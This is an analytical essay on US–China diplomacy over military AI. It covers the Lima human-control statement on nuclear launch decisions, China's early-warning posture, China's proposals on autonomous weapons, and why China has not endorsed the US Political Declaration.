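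All of these figures are outside estimates. China's white paper gives no number and describes the force as the minimum that national security requires. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, objects that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging how fast the arsenal grows.

Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that the build-up is mainly due to China's fear that the United States could destroy most of its missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest. On this account, China wants a reliable ability to strike back, as it did when the Soviet Union was its main enemy, but needs a larger force to achieve this against the United States. Other scholars whom Cheng reviews give more weight to Xi's ambitions for national power or to a possible war over Taiwan. If Zhang is right, China has a strong motive to launch its missiles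 before incoming warheads can destroy them.

The Department of Defense believes that China is working towards this, and uses the term "early warning counterstrike". China would fire back after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead exploded. The department cites several developments:

- China has put up satellites that probably carry infrared sensors. They can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.
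- Large ground-based radars can probably confirm the satellites' warning and supply more data.
- In December 2024 the Chinese military launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre.
- China has likely loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles.

The test launches are reported events, but the load in the silos and the purpose of the satellites are intelligence judgements, which are weaker evidence. China says the satellites are for communications, which Cheng doubts because so little about them is public. The white paper acknowledges improvements in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", which supports part of the American account. But Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that this does not confirm a plan to launch before impact. A country can also want early warning so it can move its mobile missiles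 and protect its leaders.

Cheng considers the new posture likely but cannot say how it would work. China might require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, as the United States does, and might keep the option of waiting for an explosion before it responds. Cheng cites an estimate by the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen that leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. AI could become attractive under that time pressure because software can sort signals and compare options faster than a staff can. The Department of Defense does not mention AI in its account of early warning counterstrike, but elsewhere in the same report it describes a Chinese concept for conventional war that would use AI to process information and speed up decisions. The idea that China will use AI in the same way for nuclear warning is an inference, though a reasonable one.

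Launching on warning could conflict with China's no-first-use policy. China could say that the enemy had struck first if the warning were correct, but if it launched on a false warning, it would have started a nuclear war by mistake. The Lima sentence would still allow launching on warning as long as a person gave the order. The United States, which keeps the option of launching under attack itself, had little interest in a sentence that forbade the practice.

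The broader texts would have constrained China more. Under the three-power formula, other states could ask who checks a warning before it reaches Xi, and under the UN resolution they could ask China to publish a policy on the matter. China would also have trouble saying where its nuclear systems end. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), an annual estimate, lists 250 launchers but only 100 nuclear warheads for the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If the two versions share command networks, a rule for nuclear command would extend into China's conventional missile force. The Lima sentence avoids this problem because it applies only to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

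### The charge of cheap talk

The Lima sentence comes close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and that nobody can verify. A government that means to keep its word and one that doesn't would both send such a message, so it reveals little about which kind of government sent it. China had no known plan to automate launch decisions, the sentence did not restrict its build-up or early warning programme, and no procedure existed for checking compliance.

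Kimball considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident that AI in nuclear command could cause. Most of the dangers he lists arise before the decision, at steps the Lima sentence does not cover. They include manipulated data, false confidence in a picture of events assembled by software, and counterstrike options devised by algorithms.

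One reply is that even a low shared baseline has value, because either country can now cite the sentence to the other. The General Assembly has since used it as a model in resolution 80/23, which urges other states to make similar declarations. Russia stated in a report to the 2026 NPT conference, quoted by Kimball, that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. All five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty have therefore now made some public statement on the matter. Russia's statement should not be credited to Lima, since Russia described its approach as unchanging. The five statements also do not form a common rule, because each covers a different part of the process.

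Another reply is that China had never said this publicly before, as The Public's Radio, a Rhode Island station, reported at the time. A public statement gives other governments something to cite if China's behaviour or language changes. The history of China's no-first-use policy suggests that this can matter. When China left the policy out of its 2013 defence white paper, foreign analysts asked whether it had been abandoned, and Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, publicly denied any change. China's 2019 and 2025 white papers stated the policy explicitly. Cheng connects this to China's wish to look like a responsible nuclear power. Dropping the human-control sentence could now raise similar questions, which is a real but modest constraint. It would apply only if China changed its public position, because other states would probably never learn of a secret change in how its software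 worked.

Supporters also saw the statement as a basis for further talks. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries were "building a foundation" for work on nuclear risk and on AI safety. There has been little sign of progress on nuclear risk. The Department of Defense wrote in December 2025 that China had shown no willingness to advance discussions on nuclear risk reduction, either with the United States or among the five nuclear-weapon states, "except for affirming" human control. Defenders of the statement can cite this as evidence that Lima was an exception to a pattern of refusal, while critics can point out that it had led to nothing more after a year. In July 2026 Kimball still found that the major nuclear powers had held no sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

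In September 2024, two months before Lima, China notified the United States and several other countries before firing an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific. American officials welcomed the notice and asked for a regular notification arrangement, but the Department of Defense reports that China has shown "no appetite" for one. Outsiders could have seen whether China kept to such an arrangement, but they cannot see whether it keeps to the human-control sentence.

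The statement is therefore easiest to defend as a public marker and hardest to defend as a foundation for talks. It is also hard to believe that China gave up nothing by agreeing to it, since the negotiation took a year or more.

### Why China hesitated over a cheap promise

China may have worried more about the questions that would follow the sentence than about the sentence itself. If a government affirms human control, others can ask how it ensures that control, and a useful answer involves warning times, chains of command and launch procedures, which China prefers not to discuss. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. The Lima sentence meets that standard because it states a policy without disclosing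 anything about nuclear forces.

Secrecy is more useful to the weaker side, because a country with a small arsenal can deter a stronger enemy partly by leaving it unsure how many missiles would survive an attack. If Chinese leaders fear for the survival of their forces, as Zhang argues, they have reason to see requests for detail as attempts to find weaknesses. The same fear would make them wary of any talks on command systems, even when the proposed first step is harmless.

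China has another reason for caution because the arsenals are unequal. The white paper says no risk-reduction measure can apply universally, because the nuclear-weapon states differ too much in their forces, policies and security. It also assigns "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament to the countries with the largest arsenals, meaning the United States and Russia. Liang writes that China has long used this position to justify avoiding serious arms control. The position may be both self-serving and sincere, since a formally equal rule can restrict a country more if it is still building its arsenal.

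China also had some grounds to fear that a small commitment on human control would lead to larger ones, including limits on its forces. The three-power formula first appeared in a paper that also called for a halt to fissile material production and greater openness about budgets. In 2026, Kimball likewise proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, partly to create better conditions for talks on AI in nuclear command. By his figures, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 launchers each, and China has about 550, including silos it has not yet filled.

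Human control was an American priority. China's own proposal for reducing nuclear risk is a mutual promise of no first use, which it put forward again in July 2024 at a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review conference. The United States has never agreed to such a promise. The Department of Defense complains that China cites no first use, along with US policy on Taiwan, as a reason to refuse substantive talks on accidental nuclear war. From China's perspective, agreeing to the human-control sentence meant helping to advance the US agenda while China's own proposal went unanswered.

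These explanations are inferences from China's wider nuclear policy. No Chinese official has publicly given any of them as the reason for the delay, and the white paper appeared a year after Lima. They do fit what China accepted, which was a statement of intent that applied to both countries, disclosed nothing and set no date for another meeting.

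## What rules for military AI does China itself propose?

China called for human control of weapons three years before Lima. In December 2021 it submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place. The paper says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries should try to ensure people can suspend them at any time. It does not explain which systems are relevant or what control requires, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

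In the rest of the paper, China says that countries should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and that they should make sure new weapons comply with the laws of war, train operators, and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could cause serious harm. It proposes no deadlines or inspections.

In 2021 China asked countries to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The presidents' general sentence on military AI, the broadest statement China affirmed in Lima, uses almost the same words. This makes it less likely that China left the sentence out of its short readout because it disliked the content.

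Xi announced a second document, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is mainly about civilian AI. Its one sentence on armed forces repeats the call for prudence and responsibility. Its line about keeping AI under human control addresses the organisations that develop AI, not military commanders.

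China's most detailed recent proposals are in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a reply to a UN request for views on military AI. China submitted it in April 2025, five months after Lima, but left out the Lima sentence and any mention of nuclear weapons. The passage on military AI in the November 2025 white paper by China's State Council Information Office also omits both. It says human control should "prevent unauthorized actions" and that people, rather than weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. China has therefore kept its nuclear promise separate from its general proposals on military AI.

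China's proposals have changed little. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, set out four principles to the First Committee: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes Sun as saying that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control", which is similar to what China said in 2021.

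### Who should write the rules

China now presents the UN as the proper place to make rules for military AI. Its 2021 paper asked for a "universal international regime" and for "multilateralism, openness and inclusiveness", but did not name the UN. In October 2025, Sun (2025), in *Statement at the General Debate*, told the First Committee that the UN "should be the main platform" for discussing military AI. The United States and the REAIM hosts launched their texts between the two statements, so China's stronger emphasis on the UN may partly be a response to them.

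China has not ruled out forums outside the UN. Its April 2025 submission supported the UN's "due role" and welcomed inclusive platforms open to all parties. At UN talks on military AI in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, asked that the UN play "an appropriate role", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Neither statement prevents China from endorsing a summit text if the summit is open enough.

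The argument for using the UN is that states can participate equally. Every state has a seat in the General Assembly, whereas the hosts of a summit choose whom to invite and usually write the first draft. In the 2023 Initiative, China called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" and a stronger voice for developing countries. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

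China objects to rules made by blocs partly because they could be used to justify sanctions. The State Council Information Office writes in a white paper that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal norms, "still less serve as an excuse for sanctioning and suppressing other nations". If a group of US allies agreed on a code for responsible military AI, even a non-binding one, they could later cite China's failure to meet it as grounds for restricting trade. China would add to the code's authority by endorsing it. The white paper does not name the US declaration or REAIM, so applying the objection to them is an inference.

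The demand that countries refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" is aimed mainly at the United States. The white paper says "a certain country" is seeking "absolute strategic superiority". Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sun accused the United States by name of being obsessed with such advantages, citing its nuclear spending, its alliances and its planned Golden Dome missile defence system. AI that helped the United States find or intercept Chinese missiles would fit the complaint.

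China has never defined "absolute", and the word does not rule out a smaller advantage. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Liu Guozhi, a Chinese lieutenant general, as calling the use of AI in warfare a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". China could overtake the United States and still deny that its advantage was absolute. At least as China interprets it, the principle therefore constrains the country that is ahead more than its rivals.

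China also uses its papers on military AI to defend access to technology. In 2021 it asked countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and to protect every country's right to technological progress and peaceful uses. The targets include export controls, which the Chinese delegation pressed the Americans about in Geneva. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, noted that the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology three times. The resolution urges countries to lift "undue export control measures".

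Many developing countries have their own reasons to support this demand, but China would benefit directly. The demand is hard to meet because the same chips can train a medical model or a targeting model. The United States restricts them because of their military use, and China objects because the restrictions also limit civilian uses such as medicine. A text on military AI that doesn't cover access to technology leaves out something China has asked for since 2021.

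### The "unacceptable" autonomous weapon

China's most specific proposal is a ban on certain autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The examples in the last column below do not come from China.

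| Characteristic | How China defines it | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload, and the means to use it | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone that needs a person to approve each target |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | A loitering munition that obeys an abort command |
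| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A missile that attacks only what it classifies as a tank |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Any weapon with software that cannot change after launch |

The proposed ban covers weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks even one falls outside it. Suppose an army sends armed drones into an area to destroy any vehicle their software identifies as military, without anyone approving each attack. A commander can recall the drones, they ignore everything except vehicles, and their software does not learn in flight. They lack at least three of the five characteristics, so the ban would not apply, even if they regularly mistook ambulances for troop carriers.

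The drones might still not be "acceptable", a label China reserves for weapons that are always under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the laws of war. If the enemy jammed the drones' radio link, the commander could no longer recall them, so they would fail this test without meeting all five criteria for a ban. The working paper does not explain how states should treat weapons that fall into neither category.

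The wording of the list is also ambiguous. China writes that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" these five. This could mean that a weapon might need further characteristics before states ban it, which would make the definition even narrower, or that states could later add other grounds for a ban. A glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Chinese university, keeps the ambiguity but says unacceptable systems "should meet" the five, which supports the view that a weapon needs all of them.

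A ban this narrow would add little to existing law. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon that kills regardless of its target is unlawful whatever its other features. Commanders also have little use for a weapon they cannot stop and whose abilities they cannot predict. Like the Lima sentence, the proposal rules out something few armed forces would want.

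China proposed the same five characteristics in 2018, and Lawfare called that version very narrow, with many exclusions. In April that year, China told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that want a ban, that it supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. The 2022 working paper does not directly address this distinction, but it suggests following the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits their use and transfer but not their development.

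China gives several reasons for keeping the definition narrow. It argues that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and limit peaceful uses of the technology. Autonomy can also raise no humanitarian concerns, as in a reconnaissance drone that flies itself but plays no part in killing. Because much of the technology has civilian uses, China expects a broader discussion to cause more disagreement and make a result less likely. These are reasonable arguments against banning all autonomy in weapons, but they do not explain why a weapon should need all five characteristics to meet the definition. For example, a ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop would still allow reconnaissance drones.

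Other states also want to keep the Geneva talks narrow. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, while most states wanted to delete it. Support is growing for a two-level structure like China's, with some weapons prohibited and the rest restricted. But in the version they describe, the prohibition would cover any autonomous weapon that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, a much larger group than weapons with all five of China's characteristics.

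Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's definition protects many of the weapons China is developing. He also warns that commanders are harder to hold responsible for an unlawful attack when the weapon is highly autonomous but has some human involvement. Mako says China demands "meaningful human control", but China's 2021, 2022 and 2025 papers call only for "human control", a less demanding standard that a supervisor who can press a stop button might satisfy.

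### Where Chinese and US principles match

China and the United States agree on the basics. Both have joined the Geneva consensus on human responsibility and accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. China's 2021 paper calls for operator training and for accountability, with humans as the "final subject of responsibility". The US-drafted Political Declaration also asks for human accountability, legal compliance, training and testing.

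In 2021 China asked countries to improve their capacity to assess the security of AI. It proposed testing later, in April 2025, when it called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" for military AI. It has not said what the tests would require of a military system or whether anyone outside the country doing the testing should see the results. Countries would set up their own legal and regulatory systems "based on their national conditions".

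China must check whether new weapons are lawful because it is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Mako finds that it reveals very little about these legal reviews, too. He adds that other major powers are not much more open about the autonomous weapons they are building.

China and the United States differ on the legal status of these principles. In the Geneva talks, the United States argues that human control and judgement are useful ways to comply with the law but that existing law does not require them. It also opposes new binding rules. China says relevant weapons "must" be under human control and conditionally supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers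 such as the United States and Russia.

On paper, China accepts more legal limits on military AI than the United States does. It has also called for human control, accountability and legal compliance for years, so these principles are unlikely to be why it stayed out of the Political Declaration or the Seoul Blueprint. It more likely objects to who wrote those texts, the other commitments they contain, or the absence of its own demands about technology and military advantage. The United States would find those demands hard to accept because agreeing to them would undermine its case for export controls.

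### A principled preference or a way to delay?

China may prefer the UN because it sincerely believes that rules get their legitimacy from universal participation. It takes the same position on cyberspace and outer space. For space, China and Russia have even proposed specific limits, in a 2008 draft treaty against weapons in orbit that they updated in 2014. Other governments also worry about separate initiatives. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI records the view that efforts outside the UN could cause fragmentation and undermine more inclusive ones.

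The space treaty China proposes would constrain the United States, which China accuses of planning to put weapons in space. Proposing it therefore does not show that China would accept similar binding rules on technology it wants to use itself.

The other reading is that China prefers the UN because UN talks are slow and easy to block. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons. The CCW's expert group works by consensus, so any member can stop an agreement. China supports negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature", and wants states to seek consensus first on which weapons count and what the rules should cover. The talks have been stuck on those questions for years, partly because China defines the weapons narrowly. Mako calls China's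 position comfortable and low-risk for this reason.

China has also long supported a treaty. According to a summary of *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China backed a binding protocol and was already asking for agreement on a definition.

China's choice of the CCW is hard to explain by a wish for universal participation alone. Some states have no diplomats in Geneva, where the CCW meets, but all are represented in New York, where the General Assembly can decide by majority vote. China takes advantage of this when it submits its own resolution on peaceful uses of technology. If including every country were its main aim, it would have reason to favour the General Assembly for autonomous weapons too.

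The CCW includes the major military powers, and a treaty without them would achieve little. Most states, including many that want strict rules, still consider it the best place for these talks. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a CCW meeting that November, China said it wanted "substantive progress as soon as possible". But American and Russian opposition has kept a binding treaty out of reach, so China can support one in principle without having to decide whether to accept strict terms.

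Reputation may matter as well. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, argues that China submitted its 2021 paper to present itself as a responsible international player. This motive is compatible with both readings, since a government can believe in the UN, benefit from its slowness and want credit for supporting it.

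If China cares mainly about legitimacy, it should usually support specific proposals from UN bodies, even if it would have preferred other wording, whereas if it mainly wants to avoid early limits, it should hold back at the UN too. China abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons and very probably on the one about AI in nuclear command. It did not vote against either, but the UN's universal membership was not enough to win its support.

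## What does the US Political Declaration ask of states, and why has China not endorsed it?

The United States set out its principles for military AI in the Political Declaration, which it launched at The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November. China has not endorsed the declaration, although many of these principles, such as training, testing and legal compliance, also appear in China's papers.

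The revised two-page *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" take within their own armed forces. It also lists six things that endorsing states "will" do, which commit them to a continuing process.

### The ten measures

The endorsers divided the work among three groups at their first meeting, in March 2024, as Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports. The groups cover every measure except A, which is about adopting the principles.

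| Purpose | Measure | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A | Make sure their armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Oversight | B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and consider using AI to protect civilians better |
| Oversight | C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons |
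| Oversight | D | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Accountability | E | Make sure staff take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use military AI |
| Accountability | F | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit |
| Accountability | G | Train the people who use AI systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias |
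| Assurance | H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them |
| Assurance | I | Test systems throughout their lives, and monitor those that keep learning |
| Assurance | J | Adopt safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves |

Suppose an army buys software that picks out tanks in drone footage. Under the US Political Declaration, lawyers should check that the army can use it lawfully, and a senior official should oversee its development and deployment. Engineers should define its task, test it on that task and keep records that the army's own auditors can follow. Operators should learn when it tends to fail, and the army should have a way to respond if it does. The declaration bans no weapon and sets no minimum level of human control, so the army could still connect the software to a missile.

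Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which gives each government a lot of discretion. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that safeguards and testing should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A declaration that covers both payroll and weapons could hardly set a single standard. They also explain that measure D refers only to "unintended" bias because an armed force might introduce bias deliberately, for example by setting its promotion software to favour air defence officers.

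More importantly for China, they write that measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment examine its systems. China could therefore carry out all ten measures without showing a foreign government any data or code.

### What endorsers agree to do next

The six undertakings reach further outside a country's own armed forces. Endorsing states will:

- implement the measures;
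- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones that the endorsing states find appropriate;
- promote the measures to the rest of the world, including in other forums.

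A state that endorses the declaration late gains a say in later revisions, but the original text and first agenda are already set. It also promises to promote that text to other states. China would then be recommending an American draft to governments it is trying to interest in its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

The March 2024 meeting shows some of what joining involved. More than 150 representatives of 60 countries met near Washington for two days. Forty-six of the countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, and the other 14 attended as observers without endorsing it. According to Breaking Defense, the agenda "drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach", including its AI ethics principles and an online toolkit for officials. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, and Austria led the one on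 oversight.

US officials denied that they wanted to impose American standards. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the meeting, said "we don't have a monopoly on good ideas". Other countries led two of the three groups, but the United States kept a leading role in the most technical one, and its defence department supplied much of the material discussed.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

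The United States launched the first version alone. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, pointed out that the supposedly multilateral document had only one signatory. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey by the American Society of International Law, found that the United States had still announced no endorsers by October.

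*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, lists that version's twelve practices almost word for word. *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, dates the revised text to 9 November. The two versions differ in several ways.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
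|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use | Nothing |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible military AI | Have armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
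| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation; no auditor specified | Transparent to and auditable by a state's own defence staff |
| Shutting systems down | Design systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them | Adopt safeguards, with deactivation as one example |
| Automation bias | Nothing | Train users to reduce it |
| Protecting civilians | Nothing beyond legal compliance | Consider using AI to improve their protection |
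| Exports of military AI | Discuss how to apply the practices to them | Nothing |

*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) describes most of the changes as minor or as improvements. However, the change on shutting systems down seems to weaken the declaration. In February, states were to build in the ability to deactivate a system, but by November this was only an example of a safeguard they might choose. China's 2021 paper is firmer on this point, calling for weapons that people can suspend at any time.

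The six undertakings include commitments to keep discussing the practices and to promote them, although Depp also writes that the revision dropped both. The undertaking to release information about implementation seems to have been new in November. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* summarises the February undertakings as including a public commitment to the practices but no such release, although the February text had already asked states to publish their principles.

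The February version asked states to take "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, a phrase from the Pentagon's ethics principles. The November version changed this to "proactive steps", the phrase in NATO's principles, which Steene and Jenks quote alongside the American ones. So when the United States opened its draft to other governments, at least some of the wording changed from the Pentagon's to that of NATO, the main US military alliance.

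The removal of the nuclear clause was the most important change. In February, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had called the clause a "cardinal proposal". Depp explains that many of the states that went on to endorse the declaration did not want to constrain nuclear weapons in a way that might legitimise them. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give the same explanation in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, but they cite Depp, so they don't independently confirm it. Neither source names a state that objected.

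The account is plausible because most endorsers have no nuclear weapons, and Austria, which took over the group on oversight, is a leading supporter of a complete ban on them. The Seoul summit's nuclear clause includes a disclaimer about a nuclear-free world that addresses the same objection.

There is no sign that the United States removed the clause to attract China. If the clause had been China's main objection, China could have endorsed the later version, but it endorsed neither. Depp urged Washington to pursue the nuclear promise separately with China and the other nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, also proposed a separate commitment among nuclear powers and thought it "could be an easy win". The United States and China made a weaker version of that promise in Lima ten months later, but Sullivan's account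 suggests the negotiation was difficult.

### Who endorsed it, and what remains of it

Endorsements came quickly once the United States had revised the text. Harris announced the first group on 1 November 2023, and by 13 November, two days before Biden met Xi at Woodside, the U.S. State Department had listed 45 states besides the United States. Kahn counted 49 endorsers in January 2024, and Breaking Defense counted 53 besides the United States in March. Palayer and Bruun put the total at 58 at the end of December 2024, the latest firm figure. Some counts include the United States and others do not, but growth had clearly slowed by then.

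The endorsers include states that are not American allies, such as Singapore, Malawi, Libya and neutral Austria. Among nuclear-armed states, the only known endorsers are the United States, Britain and France. China and Russia have not endorsed, and neither had India, Pakistan or Israel when Depp wrote in March 2024. China's absence is therefore typical of nuclear powers outside NATO. Staying out is not always a sign of hostility, since Norway, a NATO member, had not endorsed by that date either.

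Work under the declaration ended with the Biden administration or soon after. Just Security reports that the process "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025, after one plenary meeting and the creation of the working groups. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) refers to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that the REAIM summits could take over some of it. Neither account mentions a formal American withdrawal, and the declaration still exists as a text that states have endorsed, but the United States no longer leads any work on it.

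Trump still accepts at least one of the Declaration's principles. In June 2026 he told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, but acknowledged the need to maintain oversight of autonomous weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The order applied to his own government and did not revive the discussions with other endorsers.

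### The charge that it constrains nobody

Critics said from the start that the declaration was too weak. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the Arms Control Association, called the principles commendable but not readily enforceable. He argued that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went further and called the declaration an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty on autonomous weapons.

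The United States replied that the declaration's value would come from the follow-up. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". She said the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards they had accepted. Governments met privately so that they could discuss practical problems with one another.

Kahn defends the declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reduces the risk of war by making each side's intentions and behaviour easier to read. Cold War examples include a hotline between Washington and Moscow and advance notice of large troop movements. On this view, a declaration can be useful without penalties because it encourages armed forces to field more reliable systems and explain what they are doing. Depp replied to the campaigners that treaty talks had stalled, partly because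 of the United States, Russia and China, and that voluntary norms could adapt faster and might later become the basis for a treaty.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, raised the opposite objection. He argued that the United States should not accept restrictions that international law does not require, because they could hamper its commanders. Depp replied that practices such as preventing unintended behaviour also make a weapon useful.

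The critics have the stronger case on enforcement, and events since have weakened the American reply. The promised follow-up stopped within about a year of the first meeting, before it could show much effect on how armed forces behave. Confidence-building measures such as hotlines also depend on the adversary taking part, and the declaration lacked the countries with which the United States most needed to build confidence.

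If the text constrains so little, China would have lost little military freedom by endorsing it, so the ten measures alone are less likely to explain China's absence.

### Possible reasons for China's absence

China does not appear to have publicly explained why it has not endorsed the declaration. Its official statements support some possible reasons in general terms, but outsiders have inferred the connection to the declaration.

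The clearest evidence from China itself is its stated preference for the UN as the forum. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China recommended working through the UN at the Hague summit, where the United States presented its framework. This fits what Chinese diplomats have said since. But according to most accounts, this preference did not stop China from endorsing the Call to Action at the same summit, although that text did not come from the UN either.

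The Call to Action came from the Dutch and South Korean hosts, while the declaration came from the United States. This gives some support to the idea that China stayed out of the declaration because it was American, but the declaration was also far more detailed, which could also explain China's decision. No Chinese statement gives US authorship as the reason, and China's complaints about rules made by blocs do not name the declaration.

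The declaration resembles Pentagon policy, which makes its American authorship a more serious obstacle for China than the US name alone would be. US officials were open about the resemblance. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said the declaration "builds on" American work on ethical AI and autonomous weapons, as Defense and Munitions reported. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethics principles, and cite the senior reviews in its directive on autonomous weapons as an example of the oversight in measure C. The United States could endorse the declaration largely by continuing its existing practices, but China's armed forces would have to adopt, under measure A, principles that their main potential opponent had written for itself, which would be awkward even if they agreed with all of them. This is an inference from the American sources, and it would be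 stronger if a Chinese official had made the same complaint.

Export controls may have added to China's distrust. On 7 October 2022, four months before the Hague summit, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, arguing that these would help China modernise its armed forces. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, two weeks before Harris announced the first endorsers. Washington was inviting countries to develop military AI responsibly while trying to stop China from developing the most advanced kinds. The declaration does not address access to technology, which China has demanded in its own papers since 2021.

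China's anger about the controls is well documented, especially from the Geneva talks, but outside observers have only inferred that it explains why China has not endorsed the declaration. The timing also suggests that this anger is not a complete explanation, because China accepted some texts on military AI despite the controls. China endorsed the Hague text when the first controls were already in force, and Xi affirmed the nuclear sentence in Lima after they had been tightened.

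The February version's line on exports concerned countries' own sales of military AI. That might have worried China, which sells armed drones abroad, but the line was gone by November.

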